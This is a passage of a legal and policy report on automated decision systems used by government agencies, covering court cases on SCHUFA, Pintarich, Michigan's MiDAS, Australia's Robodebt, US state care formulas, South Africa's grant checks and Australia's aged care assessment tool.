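Officers had an explicit reminder, training and a form, and they still released almost nobody. This is strong evidence against relying on a reminder alone, at least in an office whose managers favour detention. ICE never restored the old recommendations, so it is unknown whether doing so would have worked better.

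In 2025 the government began interpreting immigration law as requiring detention for anyone who entered the country illegally, however long ago. That interpretation would leave officers no decision to make in many of these cases. The federal appeals court for New York rejected it in April 2026, though two other appeals courts had accepted it, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*.

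### The Home Office's tool for immigration cases

The British Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. It makes recommendations about deportations, the conditions of immigration bail, and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens keep the right to live in Britain after Brexit. The campaign group Privacy International learned this from training materials obtained through freedom of information requests.

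According to the group, officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. EIN, an information service on immigration law, attributes the same account to the *Guardian* and adds that officials must also tick boxes giving their reasons for a rejection. Rejecting a recommendation may take only a few more minutes than accepting it, but for a caseworker with a long list, as for Lund's caseworker, that leaves less time for other files.

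EIN compares the program with an older one that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. The Home Office abandoned the older program in 2020 after campaigners challenged it in court. An official who saw a red label knew the application was considered risky but still had to decide what to do about it. IPIC proposes the action itself, so the official can finish the case by agreeing.

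The Home Office has maintained that the system applies rules and that a person remains responsible for every decision. Figures on how often officials reject the system's recommendations would partly test this claim. Outsiders have seen only parts of the documentation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, decided in one case that the Home Office could withhold passages whose release might harm immigration controls (ICO decision notice IC-304527-Q0F2).

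Privacy International filed a formal complaint about the program with the same regulator on 18 August 2025. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, it argues that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review and don't learn enough about the tools to challenge them. The complaint also covers a program that reviews electronic monitoring of people on immigration bail. Computer Weekly reported that the regulator could ban the Home Office from using such tools unlawfully, and that the group's earlier complaint about GPS tags on asylum seekers had succeeded. These are a campaign group's allegations, and the training materials cannot show how carefully officials read the files before accepting the program's output.

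### When the law treats the output as the decision

The complaint raises a legal question that the court avoided in *Velesaca*: whether software can legally count as making a decision that an official formally makes. In the EU, the answer depends on Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour.

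The second paragraph makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises while protecting the person's rights, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the third paragraph entitles the person to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. The fourth restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records. Public agencies usually rely on legal authorisation, and some national laws authorise many such decisions.

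A final automated decision about a disability benefit clearly falls under the article. The article also covered a platform company's practice of closing accounts, with no human assessment, when its software flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The National Law Review reports that 171 people complained and that a European data protection authority imposed a substantial fine, which the company could still appeal.

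Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which makes it harder to apply when an official is involved. Read literally, the word would let an agency escape Article 22 by having someone click "accept". European data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidance in 2018, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance does not bind courts, however, and it left open how Article 22 applies when one organisation computes a score and another decides.

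### SCHUFA

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the figure to banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions.

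OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which declined to act, and she sued it. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether computing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court gave "decision" in Article 22 a broad meaning that could include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. On the effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. It concluded that the score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

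The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank how the score worked, but the bank would not know, and SCHUFA, which did know, could reply that it had decided nothing. Treating the score as the decision gives her rights against the organisation that can explain it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. A German provision on credit scores might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

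The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. "Almost all cases" was clearly enough. It is unclear whether a score that accompanied refusals in 60 per cent of cases would be, and the answer could depend on what else the bank considered. As described earlier, the agreement rate also doesn't prove reliance, since a bank's staff might refuse the same people without the score.

Benefits agencies often compute and use their own scores, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court does not arise in the same form. An agency might argue that *SCHUFA* covers only scores that pass from one organisation to another. But the Court's broader reasoning concerned the score's effect on the person, and a claimant is no better protected when one agency both computes the score and acts on it.

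Austria's highest administrative court seemed to accept this two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. The public employment service, the AMS, had planned to use a program that estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work and sorted jobseekers into three groups, which affected the help they would get. Counsellors could change the grouping. The data protection authority had banned the system in 2020, and a lower court had overturned the ban, partly because counsellors made the final decision. The higher court applied *SCHUFA* to the agency's own score and returned the case to the lower court, because the outcome depended on how much counsellors would rely on the score in practice.

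Such rulings about public bodies still seem rare. The Conseil d'État may have to address the point in the challenge to France's family benefits score, where the agency's own ethics advisers warned about it. British courts do not have to follow *SCHUFA* because the Court decided it after Brexit, and Parliament rewrote the UK version of Article 22 in 2025. The new test is whether there was meaningful human involvement, so what IPIC's users do before they click would still matter.

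### Pintarich

An Australian court reached almost the opposite result in 2018, when a taxpayer argued that a computer-generated letter counted as a decision. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum in tax and interest. After he discussed the debt with an officer, he received a letter in December 2014 offering to settle it if he paid about A$839,000 by the end of January. According to the letter, the figure included the interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

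The officer had typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer produced a letter that went out without the officer checking the text. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, two of the three Federal Court judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly, and the letter expressed a conclusion that the officer had not reached. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

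Justice Duncan Kerr argued in dissent that the idea of a decision has to adapt as agencies automate more of their work, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that a citizen reasonably understood as its decision. His view seems fairer on these facts, since Pintarich had borrowed money because of an official letter and could not have known how the officer had produced it. But the majority's reasoning makes sense for a clerical error. If a misprint had offered to cancel every taxpayer's interest, few people would think the state had decided to do so.

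The program in *Pintarich* only merged an officer's entries into standard text, so the case is weak authority on software that applies a rule or predicts behaviour. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. Where no such statute applies, the majority's test could produce odd results. If Lund received a letter granting her benefit but no one had thought about her claim, the agency might deny having granted it. If the letter refused the benefit, she might have trouble seeking review under a law that covers only "decisions", though she could argue that the agency had failed to decide her claim.

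Treating the score as a decision in *SCHUFA* gave OQ rights that the credit agency wanted to avoid, while finding that the letter in *Pintarich* was not a decision released the tax office from a promise. Both courts looked beyond the formal act. The Court of Justice examined the score behind the bank's refusal, and the Australian majority examined what the officer had actually considered before the letter was sent.

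### What a signature is worth

An agency that relies on officials' signatures should therefore expect to have to prove what the officials did. If a European agency used the points system that refused Lund, she could argue that her twelve points were the decision and that the caseworker's name on it changed nothing. The agency would then need either a law that authorised the automated decision and contained safeguards, or evidence that the caseworker had judged her claim himself. A policy document naming him as the decision-maker would not be enough.

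The data that ICE had to hand over in New York are a reasonable model for such evidence, because they record the recommendation, each official's response and the outcome. An agency could also record how long each official had the file open and which documents they looked at. These records can show that a review was a sham, for example if an official spent eight seconds assessing a back injury, but they can't prove that an official thought carefully. The agency would have to plant known errors in the queue and see who caught them, as suggested earlier for testing human oversight.

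Careful review takes a lot of staff time. If Lund's caseworker spent ten minutes on each of his 200 daily files, he would need 2,000 minutes a day, more than four people's working time, not counting the time needed to overturn refusals. An agency that cannot afford this could send officials only the refusals close to the threshold, though a software fault could cause wrong refusals at any score. It could also admit that the software decides, obtain the legal authority to use it that way, and spend the money on clear notices and quick appeals. Claimants would then at least know that nobody had read their file and that they had to find any errors themselves.

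## Final decisions by software in benefits and debt collection

Several agencies have let software make final decisions about benefits and debts without the legal authority, clear notices or quick appeals that might have made this defensible. The two best-known failures were in Michigan and Australia. Both programs assumed that a person's earnings over several months had arrived evenly, and treated any difference from the person's own reports as a sign of a debt.

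### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In 2011, Michigan's unemployment agency began developing software with private contractors, meant to settle as much of each claim as possible. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* dates the first fraud flags to October 2013. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claimants' reports with records from employers and government bodies. If someone had earned money during a quarter but reported no income for any week of it, the software automatically found fraud, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019).

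Many honest people fitted that rule. Suppose a roofer earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and claims $300 a week for the other seven. He truthfully reports no income for those weeks. The software averages his $6,000 over all thirteen weeks, to about $460 a week, and treats that as income he hid. Michigan would reclaim his $2,100 and could add a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $10,500 before interest.

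Staff played no part in these fraud findings. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS flagged a case, sent a questionnaire, decided the case by logic trees (sequences of yes-or-no tests) and started collection, which could mean taking wages and tax refunds. The questionnaire was the claimant's only chance to correct a mistake before the finding, but MiDAS posted it to an online account that many people had stopped checking, and did not explain the suspicion. The software counted a failure to reply and some of the multiple-choice answers as fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

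Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months when, in December 2014, the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it, and owed $19,910. He protested online before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not look at the information he had sent until September, when it declared its findings "null and void" and returned his money.

His case was typical. When the agency finished reviewing its old cases in 2017, it reported that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. An earlier, partial count had given the better-known figure of 93 per cent. Among the 22,589 findings that involved staff, 44 per cent were wrong. Staff involvement probably helped, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, a 44 per cent error rate is dreadful for fraud accusations. The agency refunded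 about $21 million.

Bauserman and two other claimants also sued for damages, arguing that the agency had taken their property without due process. Claimants had six months to sue, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that this period began when the agency took someone's money, so two of the three claims could proceed. In the same court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Justice Megan Cavanagh held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or the law already offers an adequate remedy. She found that an appeal against a benefits decision was not adequate because it could not compensate anyone for the agency's conduct.

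The vote was four to three. Justice David Viviano objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages, and that courts could instead order the state to stop. His argument has some force as constitutional theory, but the automatic findings had ended long before 2022, so an order to stop would have given Bauserman nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 workers could now sue. The court assumed that the allegations were true without deciding whether they were. Three months later, before any trial, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

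### Robodebt and the averaged wage

Australia's benefits agency had long compared the income people reported with tax records. When the two disagreed, an officer would usually look into the case and might obtain payslips. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which ran in various versions from 2015 to 2019, software compared the records and required the person to explain any difference online. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the software divided the tax office's income figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and calculated a debt from the result.

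Australian law bases these benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an annual total does not show. In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight. It falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, reaching zero at A$1,100. Peter Walsh, a storeman, earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims the benefit for the other half. He earns nothing while claiming and correctly reports this. His employer's tax return shows A$20,800 but not the date he finished work.

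| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What Walsh earned | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Benefit he received | None (not claiming) | A$500 |
| Earnings the software assumed | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit due on that assumption | Not applicable | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$350 |

Over thirteen fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$4,550. The scheme often added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring Walsh's bill to A$5,005 even though he owes nothing.

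A finishing date would have protected Walsh, but not a casual worker who stays on the benefit all year and earns A$1,600 one fortnight and nothing the next. She is entitled to nothing in the fortnights she works and A$500 in the others, an average of A$250. The software uses her average wage of A$800 to calculate an entitlement of A$150, so she appears to owe A$100 a fortnight. The error arises because earnings above A$1,100 cannot reduce a benefit that is already zero, but averaging counts the excess as income in fortnights when she has no work.

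With steadier wages, averaging can be harmless. Someone whose earnings alternate between A$300 and A$500 is entitled to benefits of A$400 and A$300, an average of A$350, which is also what the formula gives for steady earnings of A$400. Averaging can favour the claimant when earnings hover around the A$100 allowance. A test on people with regular jobs might therefore have found little wrong. But people who claim unemployment benefits are especially likely to have irregular work, for which the method was least reliable.

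The notices made the errors harder to correct. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, found in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and left out the scheme's helpline number. Some letters went to old addresses. People who replied had to disprove the debt, although the law required the agency to establish it.

Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government consented to orders that her debt was invalid, because averaged income alone was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that she owed anything. This objection concerned evidence and legal authority, and would have applied equally if an officer had done the averaging. Officers had averaged incomes before 2015, though much less often.

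Lawyers filed a class action the same month. The government settled a year later, and the Federal Court approved the terms in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government agreed to pay A$112 million (including legal costs), to stop pursuing the invalid debts, and to accept declarations that some of its decisions were not valid. The A$112 million amounted to interest on money that the government had taken and was repaying separately.

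A Royal Commission, an official inquiry that can compel witnesses, found in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. InDaily Queensland's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) quotes its description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also found that the scheme had driven vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides, Reuters (2025) reported. The commission's evidence let the claimants reopen the settlement in 2024 and allege that officials had knowingly acted unlawfully. The government agreed to a second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs, and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

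Press reports often put the whole cost at A$2.4 billion. That figure mixes money the government paid with debts it gave up:

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Debts collected and then refunded | 751 |
| First settlement, including legal costs | 112 |
| Second settlement, compensation | 475 |
| Second settlement, legal costs and administration | up to 73.5 |
| **Paid or payable** | **up to about 1,412** |
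| Debts cancelled before anyone paid them | about 1,012 |
| **Total** | **up to about 2,424** |

The figures for the refunds and the first settlement come from The Conversation. The figure for the cancelled debts is the A$1.763 billion of unlawful debts recorded in Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment, minus A$751 million. The government had no right to the refunded or cancelled amounts, so only the compensation and the costs, about A$660 million, are a real loss to the budget.

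About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The average works out at A$3,800 each. Murphy had counted some 433,000 people with unlawful debts, so a large majority may receive nothing more, though not all were necessarily eligible. Services Australia expects the lawyers to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

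### Care hours in Arkansas

Michigan and Australia used software to accuse people of owing money, while Arkansas used it to decide how much help severely disabled people would get at home with washing, dressing and eating. According to Midpage's (2017) summary of the case, for about seventeen years a nurse had visited each person, completed an assessment and used judgement to set the weekly hours, commonly up to 56. From January 2016, a formula called Resource Utilization Groups used the assessment answers to sort people into tiers with fixed hours. Nurses still made the visits but could no longer adjust the result.

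Seven people sued the state's Department of Human Services in January 2017. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they alleged that the formula had cut hours by an average of 43 per cent, which would reduce 56 hours to about 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented them, also found mistakes in how the program handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. A nurse who saw that a person had too few hours could not correct either mistake.

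The claimants won on the issue of public notice, so the court did not need to decide whether the formula was sound. State law requires an agency to tell the public what a proposed rule will do. The department had announced that it was renewing its home care programme, but allegedly without disclosing that a formula would now set the hours. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from using the formula on the claimants in February 2017, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his order. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that in May 2018 he barred the formula until the department had adopted it properly.

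The department could not give the decisions back to nurses because the federal Medicaid agency, which helps pay for the programme, had approved it on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. A federal official wrote that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Her concern was reasonable, since nurses may treat similar people differently, but it meant Arkansas had to choose between formulas.

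The department had an emergency rule approved within days of the ruling. Griffen blocked that too and held the department in contempt. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of Griffen's order. None of these rulings awarded the claimants money for the care they had missed. In a federal case, *Elder v. Gillespie*, an appeal court in 2022 let beneficiaries seek damages from individual officials over notices that had not properly explained the cuts.

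### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho sets a yearly spending limit for each adult with developmental disabilities who receives care at home. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho, independent assessors record the person's needs, and the state's software turns their entries into a budget. In July 2011 the state changed the formula. Some budgets fell by as much as 42 per cent, according to the complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019). The lead claimant, K.W., was 30 and had an assessed functional age of 15 months.

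The notices gave the new amount but no reason for it. Suppose an earlier formula gave everyone $12,000 plus $400 for each point on a scale of need, and a new one gives $9,000 plus $300 a point. A man with 60 points falls from $36,000 to $27,000, though his needs are unchanged. Under the old formula, he would also have fallen to $27,000 if an assessor had mistakenly recorded 37.5 points. The two problems call for different appeals, but he can't tell which one he has from a letter that gives only the new amount. The state refused to explain the calculation because it considered the method secret.

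A federal judge ordered the state to restore the earlier level of services while the case continued, and an appeal court upheld the order in 2015 (Midpage, 2015). In March 2016, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled on the claims of everyone in the programme (US District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2016). He held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho, *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights*). The claimants' lawyers had found that the formula's designers discarded about two-thirds of the historical records before fitting it, because the entries were incomplete or made no sense.

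Winmill's objection therefore went further than the one in Arkansas, because better letters would not have made the formula reliable. The parties settled later in 2016, and the state promised a new system. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still had not introduced a fair one by 2024, when the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to speed up the process.

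### South Africa's bank check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who had lost their income in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, and only people with less than R624 a month in income or financial support qualify. People have to apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency checks each application against government databases of tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks the banks how much money came into the applicant's account that month.

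The bank check measures deposits, which are often not income. If a woman with no job receives R700 from her brother to pass on to their mother, the check counts it as her income and she loses that month's grant. If she then transfers the money to her mother's account, it may count against her mother too. The databases continue to list people as employed or enrolled long after they have lost a job or finished a course. In 2021, a university research unit estimated that old employment data wrongly excluded about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

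An unsuccessful applicant could appeal online, but the regulations barred any evidence she had not supplied with the original application, so her brother's explanation of the R700 would have been too late. At the appeal hearing in 2026, the claimants said that 99 per cent of such appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). That figure is weak evidence of whether the refusals were right, because the tribunal could consider nothing new and largely repeated the original check.

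In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (January 2025), the High Court of South Africa ruled for the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, which had sued in the public interest. Judge Leonard Twala struck down the online-only rule, the database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments. He also gave the state four months to produce a plan to raise the grant and the income limit. The state had asked for about two years.

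Twala mentioned that the bank check was "fully automated", but he objected mainly that it kept out people the constitution entitles to social assistance, and that the government had put up barriers to save money. The treasury replied that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and that no other check was as reliable. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary and upheld the application form's questions about gifts and donations, on the understanding that officials would not count such money as income.

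There is strong evidence that the software excluded people, but some of the most striking figures also reflect other causes. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from more than 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The regulations that made online applications compulsory also cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

Twala gave the government leave to appeal his order in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reported that one judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The court reserved judgment and does not seem to have ruled by early October. An appeal normally suspends such an order, so applicants have probably gained little from it so far.

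The cost of complying is disputed. The treasury told the High Court that excluding loans and gifts from income could add R60 billion a year, but Twala called such estimates speculative. On appeal, Damons reported a figure of up to R139 billion, while Roberts gave R93 billion to R109 billion. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people the government thinks may qualify would cost about R81 billion, so the higher figures presumably assume a larger grant or more recipients. The 2024/25 budget was R33.6 billion.

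### Why one coding error suits a class action

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. American federal courts require, among other things, that class members share a question of law or fact. Australia's Federal Court requires at least seven people whose claims raise a substantial common issue. Coglianese expected the risk of litigation to grow as software takes over decisions, and shared questions are a large part of the reason.

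Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. If 200 officials handle 500 claims each, and each official has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a rule and getting all 500 wrong, then on average two officials make this mistake and 1,000 claims are decided wrongly. The chance that more than ten officials make it in the same year is below one in 100,000. If a program decides all the claims instead, and its designers have the same 1 per cent chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 1,000 wrong decisions a year, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000.

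A program's error is easier to challenge in court than errors by officials, because a lawyer has to prove it only once. If two of 200 caseworkers made errors, she would have to find the claimants they handled and prove what each official did. Few people would spend A$20,000 on a lawyer to cancel a debt of A$1,000, but a A$2 million case is worth bringing for 100,000 people with such debts, at A$20 per person.

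A class action also makes it harder for an agency to end a case by giving in to one person. Madeleine Masterton sued over her Robodebt in early 2019, and the government recalculated the debt as zero before the court could rule on income averaging. The government could have done the same for ten more people and kept the scheme, but cancelling everyone's debt meant abandoning it.

Even when the same program affected all the claimants, however, a court may refuse to certify them as a class. Judge David Lawson did so in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the federal case over MiDAS in the Eastern District of Michigan. Due process claims often depend on individual facts, such as whether a claimant saw the questionnaire, spoke to an official, or lost any money. Claimants need a class mainly when they want money. Seven people's challenge to the Arkansas rule stopped the formula for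 everyone, and in South Africa two organisations sued without having been refused a grant themselves.

Officials can also repeat an error on a large scale if they all follow the same bad manual or, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the same harsh reading of the law. With software, though, nobody can quietly depart from the bad rule. But a uniform error is easier to undo. Once Australia had accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could use its records to identify most of the people it had charged, whereas an agency whose officials have made scattered mistakes might have to reopen every file.

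These cases are also famous because they went wrong, so they show how large a lawsuit over automation can become but not how often automation leads to one.

### Suing vendors and officials

Five former claimants sued agency officials and the private companies that helped build MiDAS, including SAS, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. American civil rights law allows people to sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting for a state, so the claimants had to show that a contractor's work counted as the state's own. A vendor can reply that it built what the agency ordered, and that the agency chose to act on the results. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, FAST and CSG were still defendants in December 2020, and the trial court said they had played key roles in developing the system. The litigation does not seem to have produced a clear precedent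 on when a vendor must pay for a faulty program.

The claim against the officials failed. A federal appeal court had let it proceed in 2019, when the judges had to assume that the allegations were true. In June 2023 a divided panel of the same court sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). American officials are immune from damages unless they personally violated a clearly established right, and responsibility for a program is usually spread among many people, each of whom decided only part of it.

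The state therefore paid with taxpayers' money, as happened in Australia. This compensates the victims but puts little pressure on the people who design such systems. An agency could require vendors by contract to share the cost of errors, though they would probably raise their prices to cover the risk. A vendor also should not have to pay for errors caused by a rule that the agency wrote.

### What the courts objected to

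No court in these cases held that an agency may never let software decide a claim. Most of the successful objections were ones lawyers had been making against human officials for decades.

| System | Objection that succeeded | What might have met it |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | No fair notice or hearing (the state settled before trial) | Letters with reasons, and a hearing before collection |
| Robodebt | Averaged income did not prove a debt | Payslips, or a statute that allowed averaging |
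| Arkansas care hours | The public had no proper notice of the formula | A new public consultation |
| Idaho budgets | An arbitrary formula and unexplained cuts | A rebuilt formula, and notices with reasons |
| South African grant | The checks excluded eligible people (under appeal) | A narrower definition of income, and appeals with new evidence |

The first three rulings were based on missing authority, missing notice and missing rulemaking. The Idaho and South African rulings fit this pattern less well, because the judges found fault with what the software measured. But an official who applied Idaho's formula by hand, or South Africa's rule to the same bank statements, would have reached the same unlawful result. The software still mattered, because it removed the nurse or benefits officer who might have noticed the mistake, and it let the agency apply the rule to everyone at once.

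Lawyers have good reason to prefer the narrower procedural objections. A judge can tell whether a public notice mentioned a formula without understanding how the formula works, whereas the Wisconsin justices in *Loomis* struggled to get even a basic account of COMPAS. But an agency can often fix a procedural fault and carry on. Arkansas had its emergency rule, which contained the same formula, in place within a week.

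## Australia's aged care assessment tool, which assessors cannot override

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has run home care for older people much as Arkansas ran care for disabled people after 2016, when nurses still made assessment visits but could not change the hours of care set by a formula. The Support at Home programme pays for help such as cleaning, cooking and gardening. A trained assessor completes a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), for each applicant. Two algorithms then set the person's funding level and place in the queue, and the assessor cannot replace either result.

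### How an interview becomes a funding level

An assessment can take up to three hours when someone has complex needs. Officials said that assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. The assessor asks about the person's body, mind and social circumstances, and may use any of eleven clinically validated tests, such as those for mobility or memory. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, one algorithm uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The other algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

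An official called the "assessment delegate" formally approves services and classifies each person under the Aged Care Act, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law. But the delegate has to classify people by the method in the rules, which for Support at Home is the algorithm. A new edition of the assessors' manual, issued the day before the launch, still allowed staff to override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, but not to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4.

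At a Senate hearing in April 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked, "So what's the point of the assessor delegate if they can't override the tool?" Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, replied that the delegate provides a check. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that she said the assessor's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately. By her account, the official checks the inputs but nobody reviews the result. The funding level is therefore a final automated decision in this report's terms, although a professional may have spent three hours with the person.

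The algorithm also leaves out the notes that assessors type into free-text fields. If a man manages at home only because his daughter lifts him in and out of bed, and she is about to move abroad, the assessor can record this and plan around it. But his funding stays the same unless one of the scored questions covers it. The notes do help the assessor write a support plan, as Atkinson said, but the plan has to fit the funding.

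### Consistency and cost

Officials told the senators that the government had decided to remove the override in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, head of the department's home support division, said that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors had approved the highest level of care in 20 to 25 per cent of cases nationally, but in up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. He also linked this discretion to overspending, because people who received more than they needed had built up A$4 billion in unspent funds.

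Local differences in health could explain part of such a gap, but probably not most of it, so there is a good case for a common standard. The algorithm's standard could still be wrong, however. Suppose ten people have identical needs and level 5 is correct for all of them. Assessors using their own judgement give four people level 5, two level 4, two level 6, one level 3 and one level 7, so they are wrong by 0.8 of a level on average. An algorithm that gives all ten people level 4 is consistent, but it is wrong by a full level every time and gives everyone too little support. Pugh's figures measure how much assessors disagreed, but not how far the algorithm's levels are from the correct ones.

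The best way to find out would be to follow people at each level and see whether their services kept them well. The Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone did this, and that experts instead estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need.

The department cites its trials, in which assessors tried the questions on 22,002 older people in 2023. It asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were fit for use. The consultants mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside human funding decisions. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding, and said that judging whether it could replace the human decision-maker was outside their scope. Fewer than 3 per cent of people in the trial, or at most 660, completed each of the tests for incontinence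 and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria. The trial presumably included even fewer people with rare, fast-moving illnesses.

The department adjusted the algorithm using more than 200,000 further assessments that assessors completed in 2024–25. This partly met the consultants' wish for a trial period, but nobody could observe how the final version worked without an override until it was already setting people's funding. Rintoul, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, reported that officials admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

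### Complaints and internal reviews

Families, assessors and advocacy groups made hundreds of complaints in the first months. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who had served on the group that helped design the tool, objected that the government had turned it into something the group never intended. According to HelloCare (2026), assessors had expected to apply their clinical judgement to the results.

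People who disagree with an assessment can ask the department for an internal review. The department had registered about 800 requests by April 2026, or roughly one for every 260 assessments if assessments ran at the half a million a year that the government expects. This low rate is weak evidence that people were satisfied, because many did not know which answers had produced their level and so had little idea what to dispute.

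The outcomes of the reviews look very different depending on how one counts them. At the April hearing, officials said that reviewers had finalised 181 requests and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent. A later count in the Aged Care Guide lists these outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
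| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

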